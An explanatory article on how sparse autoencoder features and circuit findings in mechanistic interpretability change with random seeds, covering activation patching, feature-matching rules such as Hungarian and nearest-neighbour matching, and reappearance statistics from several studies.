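# Seed Dependence of Interpretability Findings: Sparse Autoencoder Features and Circuits

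## Features, circuits and where chance enters an analysis

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal workings. Their findings are mostly about features and circuits. A feature is a concept or pattern that the network represents, such as a word being a surname or a passage being legal prose. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Almost every analysis used to find features or circuits involves random numbers and depends on choices that someone else could reasonably have made differently. A seed is the number that fixes a computation's random draws, and a finding is seed-dependent if it changes when only the seed changes.

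The best-documented case concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite another network's internal state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned list. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the seed for the SAEs' starting weights. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, two SAEs had only 30 percent of their features in common. Both SAEs minimise the same error on the same data, so they should describe the model's internal states about equally well, although Paulo and Belrose report the overlap between features and not the error for each seed. If the two descriptions are equally good, their quality gives no reason to prefer one list to the other, and it is unclear in what sense either contains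 the features that the model uses.

Most measurements of this kind come from models with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by the standards of 2026.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes vectors of numbers called activations for each token. Current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks transform each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

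The obvious way to interpret such a model is to take its neurons, the individual coordinates inside the MLP blocks, and name them one by one. This mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of feature directions $w_j$ of length one, each multiplied by a strength $a_j$. Reading off the strength of feature $i$ by projection then gives

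$$\langle w_i, x\rangle = a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle .$$

The first term is the wanted value, and the sum is interference from the other features present. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more than $d$ features must have some interference. The interference stays low as long as few features are present at once, since most of the $a_j$ are then zero. On this account, a neuron is an arbitrary axis that overlaps with many feature directions. The account comes from toy models, and Zhao treats it as a conceptual map of real networks rather than a theorem about them.

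An SAE is an attempt to recover the feature directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The encoder, the left-hand equation, turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one latent, the basic unit of an SAE. The activation function, here a ReLU, replaces negative values by zero. The decoder, the right-hand equation, multiplies each active latent by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results up to a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Together these columns form the SAE's dictionary. A latent is thus a piece of the SAE, and a feature is the concept that a researcher takes it to stand for. Training adjusts the weights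 and the bias vectors $b$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

in which the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all latents. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The sparsity penalty keeps the description short and rules out most rotations of the code. Zhao explains that without the penalty, a rotated code could reconstruct the activation just as well, so no latent would have a stable meaning. Even with the penalty, the order of the dictionary is arbitrary, and no reconstruction loss can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Zhao therefore regards an SAE as a proposal for a useful coordinate system that researchers still have to test.

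SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 penalty in a ReLU SAE discourages all activity, so it also shrinks the latents that should be strong. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because it keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest $n \times k$ values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. On activations from GPT-2 small, they found inputs that used a single latent and others that used more than 80. A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) designed in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold below which its value is zero, and directly penalises the number of active latents.

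Even a very large SAE loses some of the information in a model's activations. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Two SAEs can therefore differ in what they omit as well as in how they split the rest into latents.

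### Circuits and activation patching

Researchers describe circuits by representing the model as a graph. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph claimed to carry out a task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial part of the full model's performance, and accept that under this definition a circuit depends on the method used to find it.

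The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), the paper identifies 26 that are mainly responsible for its performance on the task. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

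The main tool for finding such heads is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The following runs test one attention head on the sentence above.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence, for which "Mary" is correct. The researcher stores the output of the head.
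2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a changed sentence in which "Mary" replaces the second "John": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The correct answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the head's output with the stored value from the clean run. Everything downstream of the head then runs as usual.

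The usual score is the logit difference (LD), the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Zhang and Nanda scale it as

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} ,$$

so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour fully. To take invented numbers, if the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run, the head scores 0.3. Repeating the patched run for every head gives a map of the heads that matter. Patching every connection separately is slow, so many studies use gradient approximations such as edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

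One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why with two small circuits. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough to recover the behaviour, and corrupting A alone has no effect. Real models contain circuits of this second kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over.

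Researchers test a candidate circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they remove (ablate) or overwrite (patch) the contribution of the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside their circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, and left the MLP blocks in place. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87 percent of the full model's.

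A high faithfulness score does not show that the circuit is the only one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful but omits half of what the model does. The score also depends on how the test is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every such test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to replace them with and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same combination of choices.

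In 2026, researchers are using SAEs to study specific questions about models and are still modifying the method. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) applies TopK SAEs to reasoning in language models, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to audit the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds per-feature timescales to an SAE that trains with BatchTopK and then uses a fixed threshold. A transcoder is a related tool that predicts an MLP block's output from its input through sparse latents, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single vector. Attribution graphs combine features and circuits. Their nodes are the latents active on a given prompt, and their edges estimate how strongly one latent influenced another or the output. Zhao advises treating large attribution scores as candidates to check by patching or ablation. The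 graph also depends on the seed used to train the dictionary that supplied its nodes.

### Where chance and choice enter

Some of the chance comes from training the model, which starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order. A different training seed would have produced different weights. Researchers then choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Training an SAE adds another set of random starting weights and an order for the activations, along with choices such as the text corpus, the layer and the number of latents. Paulo and Belrose held the data order fixed, so their result isolates the effect of the SAE's starting weights.

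For circuits, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, set the steps out as a problem in statistics. They patch corrupted values into a clean run, and define the importance of a component $e$ on one pair of inputs as

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)) ,$$

where $Y$ is the output score, $x$ the clean input, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted one, and $M_e$ the value that the component takes on the input in question. Researchers average $S$ over a finite set of prompts and pass the averages to a selection rule, which returns the circuit. Each part of this procedure leaves room for variation.

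Wang and colleagues made their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and another draw would give somewhat different averages. The choice of corrupted input, also called the counterfactual, determines what the experiment can detect, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching finds only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the answer and its position in the sentence, while exchanging the two names throughout changes the answer but not its position, so these two corruptions trace different properties. The choice of score also matters. Zhang and Nanda found that the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against that answer, which the logit difference can detect.

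The last step is to apply a cut-off, which turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, which is sensible, but only a convention. With a threshold of 0.10, a connection that scores 0.101 is included in the circuit and one that scores 0.099 is left out, and a new sample of prompts may well reverse the two. For this reason, Méloux and colleagues warn that the selection step can amplify small fluctuations in the scores into large differences between circuits.

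"Rerunning the analysis" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which of these sources the researcher allows to vary.

| Kind of rerun | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Code, model, data and seeds | Nothing, by design |
| Re-analysis | The model | The analysis seed, the data sample or the method |
| Model replication | The question and the analysis | The model: another checkpoint, or one trained separately |

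Recomputation can expose a mistake in the code or an undocumented setting, but it cannot reveal seed dependence because it repeats the same random draws. Paulo and Belrose's comparison is a re-analysis, as is the procedure of Méloux and colleagues, who resampled their original prompts with replacement to create 100 new datasets and reran the whole search on each. Makou and colleagues combined re-analysis with model replication by extracting circuits three times under each of five input conditions in each of five models of different sizes, for a total of 75 circuits.

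### The hope of a complete list

How much seed dependence matters depends on what one wants from the features. Paulo and Belrose recall an ambitious aim of early work on superposition, to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" (Elhage et al., 2022). Chris Olah, a founder of the field, wrote in 2023 that this might make it possible to check safety properties, such as a model never lying. The reasoning is that with a complete list of features, an inspector could look for every one connected with deception and verify that none ever influences an answer.

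Such a check is sound only if one correct list of features exists and the SAE has found it. If an SAE trained with a second seed finds interpretable features that the first dictionary lacks, the absence of a deception feature from the first dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none. More modest uses do not require a single correct list. A latent that predicts the model's behaviour, and changes that behaviour when researchers edit it, is useful even if another SAE would have divided the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's features as a pragmatically useful decomposition.

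Circuit researchers have made a similar assumption. Makou and colleagues observe that they habitually refer to "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit", as though each model and task had exactly one. Whether circuits or features are unique in this way is partly an empirical question. Testing it for features requires a rule for deciding when two latents from separately trained SAEs count as the same feature.

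## How the features of two training runs are compared

Comparing the first latent of one SAE with the first latent of another, then the second with the second, is uninformative because the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector and does nothing else. Replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $PW_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ with $Pb_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$ shuffles the latents. ReLU acts on each latent separately, and TopK picks the largest values wherever they stand, so the latent vector $z$ simply becomes $Pz$. The reconstruction is then

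$$W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}Pz + b_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} ,$$

the same as before. Two runs that had learned exactly the same features would almost certainly list them in different orders, so a researcher first has to work out which latent in one SAE corresponds to which in the other.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

Most studies compare the latents' decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the latent in the second that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The average of these maxima is the mean maximum cosine similarity. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this metric to the first public report on SAE interpretability, from 2022.

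Nearest-neighbour matching allows several latents to have the same counterpart. One-to-one matching gives each latent a different partner and chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity,

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\!\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right) ,$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility, although its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. For SAEs with 65,536 latents, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor.

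A small invented example shows how the two rules can differ. Each row below is a latent of the first SAE, each column a latent of the second, and each entry the cosine between them:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.20 & 0.10 \\ 0.80 & 0.72 & 0.15 \\ 0.10 & 0.30 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}$$

The highest values in the three rows are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40. If a feature counts as shared when its cosine is at least 0.75, nearest-neighbour matching finds two shared features, but both are matched to the same column. One-to-one matching pairs the latents along the diagonal, for a total of 2.07, while the next-best pairing totals 1.40. The second row's match is then 0.72, so only one feature is shared. At a threshold of 0.70, both methods find two.

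The nearest-neighbour count also depends on which SAE one starts from. The column maxima are 0.95, 0.72 and 0.40, so starting from the second SAE gives one shared feature at a threshold of 0.75 instead of two. Nearest-neighbour matching is adequate for checking whether a feature from one run appears in another. One-to-one matching is better for checking whether two runs produced the same dictionary, because near-duplicate latents cannot all be matched to the same counterpart.

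### From matches to scores

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter version of one-to-one matching. In their SAEs, a latent's encoder row and decoder direction start out identical but can diverge during training. They therefore run the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder rows and the decoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents with cosines above 0.7. In SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, the matched pairs formed a cluster of close counterparts and a cluster of largely unrelated latents. When the two matchings gave a latent different partners, the cosines were usually low in both.

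A comparison of two SAEs gives only a yes or no for each latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead estimate how often a latent would find a counterpart in a new run. They train $N+1$ SAEs with different seeds for the starting weights, choose one as the anchor and look for each of its latents in the other $N$. The estimated reappearance probability of latent $i$ is

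$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\!\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge \theta \right\} .$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor, $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $k$, and $\theta$ is the threshold, normally 0.7. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so $\hat p_i$ is the fraction of runs in which the nearest neighbour of latent $i$ meets the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if this fraction is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

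Their main experiment uses 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 activations, which gives 95 comparisons. A stable feature must therefore reappear in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most four. If the runs are independent, the standard error of $\hat p_i$ is at most about 0.05. With only three SAEs, the estimate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the method needs many more training runs than a simple comparison of two dictionaries.

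Song and colleagues propose a single score for a pair of dictionaries. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, although it is an average of cosines. For two dictionaries of $n$ latents, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert_2\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert_2} ,$$

where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs. The absolute value makes two opposite directions count as identical. That is harmless if a latent's strength can be negative, but in a ReLU SAE, two latents with opposite directions would have opposite effects.

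For the three latents above, the score is 0.69. It needs no threshold, but it doesn't show how the similarity is distributed. A score of 0.7 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.7, or that seven in ten pairs are identical and the rest perpendicular. Song and colleagues warn that a good average can hide poor agreement among rarely active latents, and they break the score down by how often the latents fire. They recommend reporting the score for SAEs that other researchers will reuse, but not as a replacement for testing whether the features describe the model faithfully.

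### How much the choice of rule matters

The two matching rules give nearly the same answer in both main studies. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared features barely changed when they used maximum cosine instead of the Hungarian algorithm, because the Hungarian algorithm also paired most latents with their nearest neighbour. The exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour was paired with another latent. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of features that each rule matched and found that the intersection was 97.8 percent of the union.

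The rules do not agree this well for every SAE. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied several criteria to the same small SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48 percent of latents had a nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but fewer than 2 percent counted as shared under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. That rule also requires one-to-one pairs and agreement between the encoders, and these figures do not show how much each requirement contributed to the difference.

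The threshold matters even when studies use the same matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues varied it for several types of SAE trained on GPT-2. As they raised it, the stable fraction fell and the unstable fraction rose for every type, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Whether one training method gives more repeatable features than another therefore depends less on the threshold than the percentage of features shared does.

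A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far from identical but much closer than chance would produce in a high-dimensional space. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, random directions usually have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. Even the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.14. An average similarity score should be judged against this kind of baseline, since 0.14 might otherwise look like weak agreement. For example, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs with little training whose reconstruction error appeared to have settled while their decoder similarity was still within 1.5 percent of the random baseline.

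The chance level is higher if all the directions share a common component. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia 160M into clusters and compared the cluster centres, which one type of SAE uses as the starting points for its dictionary. The average cosine similarity between different centres was 0.36, and it dropped to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation from the data. Without this correction, two dictionaries can look similar because their directions all contain the same mean.

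Some evidence suggests that cosine similarity tracks what latents appear to represent. Song and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each latent in two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, then had a model rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with cosines between about 0.07 and 0.11, 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for cosines above 0.58. Each average came from only 20 pairs, and the top group was too broad to show whether 0.7 is a good threshold.

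### Matching by activation and effect

Decoder cosine measures how similar two latents' output directions are, but not whether the latents fire on the same inputs or have the same downstream effects. If two latents in one run always fire together, another run may split the same activation along a different pair of directions. Latents from the two runs could then fire on the same inputs and still have a low cosine. Conversely, two latents with the same decoder direction can fire on different inputs if their encoder rows differ.

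In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measure these two kinds of agreement separately. They match latents by decoder direction, then calculate both the cosine of the directions and the correlation between the latents' activations on the same data. Across two language models and two vision models, all with 768-dimensional activations, a method could do well on one measure and poorly on the other. An SAE variant called MP-SAE came close to the best method on directions but did much worse on activations, while ReLU and TopK SAEs did relatively well on activations and less well on directions. Matching latents by their activation footprints (where they fired) gave the same ranking of the seven methods, so the matching rule affected the comparison less than the property measured after matching.

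A more demanding test is to remove each latent and see whether the model responds in the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each matched pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, then repeated the procedure with the other latent. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the two changes, the error is

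$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} ,$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect.

Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Even when the encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, the pass rate ranged from 59 to 89 percent. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept the decoder directions but moved the encoder rows to different latents. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

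A simple formula explains why many apparently good matches fail. Before the later layers run, the error between the two contributions at the edited layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activation strengths across all image positions, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two latents that fire identically have $\rho = r = 1$, so the error is $2(1-c)$. To bring it down to 0.25, their decoder cosine must be at least 0.875. At a cosine of 0.7, the error is 0.6, and even the most favourable value of $r$ would reduce it only to 0.51. The usual threshold is thus too loose if the aim is to substitute one latent for another. Li found that applying the 0.25 limit at the edited layer predicted the result at the output correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

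Li's experiment provides little support for the idea that cosine matching overlooks many functionally equivalent latents. In the three main settings, none of the 3,814 pairs with at least one cosine of 0.7 or below passed. Replacing the matched latent with a fitted combination of all the latents in the second SAE helped in at most 11 of these cases per setting. However, Li chose the pairs by decoder direction and fitted the combinations to contributions at the edited layer, so a latent with a different direction but the same effect on the output could have gone untested. The SAEs also used ReLU and came from vision models, so the pass rates may not carry over to TopK SAEs in language models.

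*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) represents each latent as a distribution over the contexts in which it fires, weighted by how strongly it fires, rather than as a single decoder vector. It compares two latents by how much one distribution must change to become the other. According to Li, the paper matches features across the layers of a language model and checks each match by replacing one feature with the other. Reducing each distribution to its average made the matches worse, which suggests that the spread of contexts contains useful information that a single vector loses.

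### When both runs start from the same seed

All these methods can match features only because the SAEs started from the same initialisation. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for different layers of its Gemma 2 language models. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection was initialised with the same seed. Earlier work had used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between adjacent layers in this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results of that work probably depend on the shared seed.

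If two SAEs of the same size start with the same random weights, each latent in one begins with an exact counterpart in the other. Training then changes the latents, but some of the original similarity may remain. A close match between layers could mean that the model carries a feature from one layer to the next, that the two latents started with the same weights, or both. Comparing the SAEs in the collection is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

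Brzozowski and Chung found a similar problem in comparisons of SAEs that start from cluster centres. Both runs used the same centres, so the distance between their dictionaries was zero before training. They argue that, to show that training leads separate runs towards the same features, researchers must start the runs from different dictionaries and track the distance between them throughout training. The corresponding control for matches between layers is to train the SAEs for each layer with different seeds and repeat the matching.

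## How many sparse autoencoder features reappear with a new seed

When only the starting weights of an SAE change, from under a third to more than nine tenths of its features reappear, depending on the type of SAE, the model and the rule for matching features. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Paulo and Belrose released the first as a preprint in January 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Gerasimov and colleagues released the second, which has many more runs, in June 2026. Both teams trained the SAEs in each comparison on the same activations in the same order, so any differences between them come from the starting weights.

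For their reference case, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. Under their strict matching rule, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. The 30 percent figure for Llama 3.1 8B comes from SAEs with about 131,000 latents, also trained on an MLP block.

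An earlier write-up by EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, gives 53 percent for a pair of Pythia SAEs with the same description and the same rule. Neither text explains the 11-point difference. The published figure is the better one to use, but the gap is a reason to treat such percentages as approximate. The write-up also gives a more lenient count, which has no cosine threshold and treats a feature as shared whenever both matchings pair the same two latents. Even by this count, more than 30 percent of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE had no counterpart.

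Training more SAEs finds counterparts for some of the unmatched latents, but only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained seven further SAEs on the Pythia activations, for a total of nine, and counted how many latents of one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Averaged over the choice of the first SAE, the answer was about 35 percent. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of a match in each new run, the share still unmatched after eight runs would be

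$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013 ,$$

or just over 1 percent. The chance of reappearing must therefore differ greatly between latents, with some returning in most runs and others in almost none. Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the unmatched share as the number of SAEs grew from two to nine. A power law that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would remain unmatched after many more runs, although nine SAEs are few for such an extrapolation.

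### Reappearance across 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this variation between latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each on a billion activations from the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs) and about 10 percent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 percent).

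The remaining 38 percent of latents must have reappeared in roughly 60 to 70 percent of runs on average for the overall average to be 75 percent. A researcher who finds an interesting latent in a single SAE of this kind therefore has a good chance of seeing it again with a new seed, but for more than a third of latents, reappearance is neither almost certain nor very unlikely.

The proportions vary a little even within the study. A separate sweep over models and layers found 45 percent stable and 8 percent unstable latents for what appears to be the same configuration, and the study again does not explain the discrepancy. Differences of a few points between settings may therefore mean little.

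### Why 42 percent and 75 percent differ

The mean reappearance probability of 75 percent corresponds to Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, because both are the average share of latents with a match in one other run. The 52 percent counts only stable latents, which needed a match in nearly every run. The closest equivalent of the 10 percent of unstable latents is the 35 percent that Paulo and Belrose could not match in any of eight runs. The GPT-2 features were much more repeatable on both comparisons.

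The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, but these differences do not explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on three layers of a version of Pythia 160M, and 53 to 57 percent of the latents were stable. Each stable latent reappears in at least 95 percent of runs, so the mean reappearance probability at these layers is at least 50 percent. The other study found 42 percent with nearly the same model and the same number of latents.

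Training length cannot explain the rest either, because longer training increases the overlap and Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens as Gerasimov and colleagues did in their main experiment. The site in the model may matter. Paulo and Belrose used the output of an MLP block for their headline figures, while the GPT-2 experiment used the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose also compared the two sites and found more overlap between SAEs on MLP outputs in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

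The matching rule is another likely cause. Using nearest-neighbour or one-to-one matching made little difference in either study, but Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to agree. The effect of that requirement is hard to separate from the effects of the site and the training settings.

### Size, sparsity, training length and layer

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings of their Pythia SAEs one at a time. The overlap between seeds fell as they enlarged the dictionary or allowed more latents to be active at once, and rose with longer training. The very low overlap for Llama fits the trend with dictionary size, because the Llama SAEs had four times as many latents as the Pythia ones. However, the ratio of latents to activation dimensions was similar in both, so the lower overlap is associated with the absolute size of the dictionary or some other property of the larger model. Llama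 3.1 8B is also the only model of its size in either study, so a general trend with model size is hard to establish.

The broader sweep by Gerasimov and colleagues shows that features in larger dictionaries are not always less repeatable. The table gives the percentages of unstable and stable latents in their smallest and largest TopK SAEs. Gemma-2 2B is the largest model they tested.

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
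|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9 | 8.8 | 33.9 | 38.7 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 48.4 | 43.3 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 42.1 | 63.4 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 46.1 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 65.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
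| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 68.1 | 50.9 |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine settings, sometimes only slightly, but the unstable share rose in only five. Layer 7 of Pythia was the most extreme case, where nearly half of the latents in the largest dictionary were unstable, but at layer 4 the larger dictionary was clearly more repeatable. The trend Paulo and Belrose found may therefore be specific to the part of Pythia they studied.

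Changing the size of a dictionary also changes which features it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, so they supplied information it lacked. The others usually increased the error because they duplicated information it already had. Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a small SAE that has separate latents for "blue" and "square" and a large one that has a single latent for "blue square".

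Gerasimov and colleagues took their cosine threshold of 0.7 from this experiment. In the GPT-2 SAEs, 0.7 roughly separated the latents that added information from those that duplicated it. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for SAEs from Gemma Scope, so the same cosine need not mean the same thing in every model.

Longer training makes features more stable across seeds, but with diminishing returns. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first, to about 10 percent after 1 billion tokens, and then levelled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion. The stable share was still rising slowly at the end.

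One proposed cause of seed dependence is feature absorption, in which a specific latent, such as one for the word "lion", takes over some of the cases that a general latent for words starting with L should cover. EleutherAI suggested in its write-up that SAEs trained with different seeds might absorb different cases. Paulo and Belrose later argued that this was probably not the main cause, because absorption becomes more common with longer training while seed dependence decreases. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream and could have missed it in MLP outputs.

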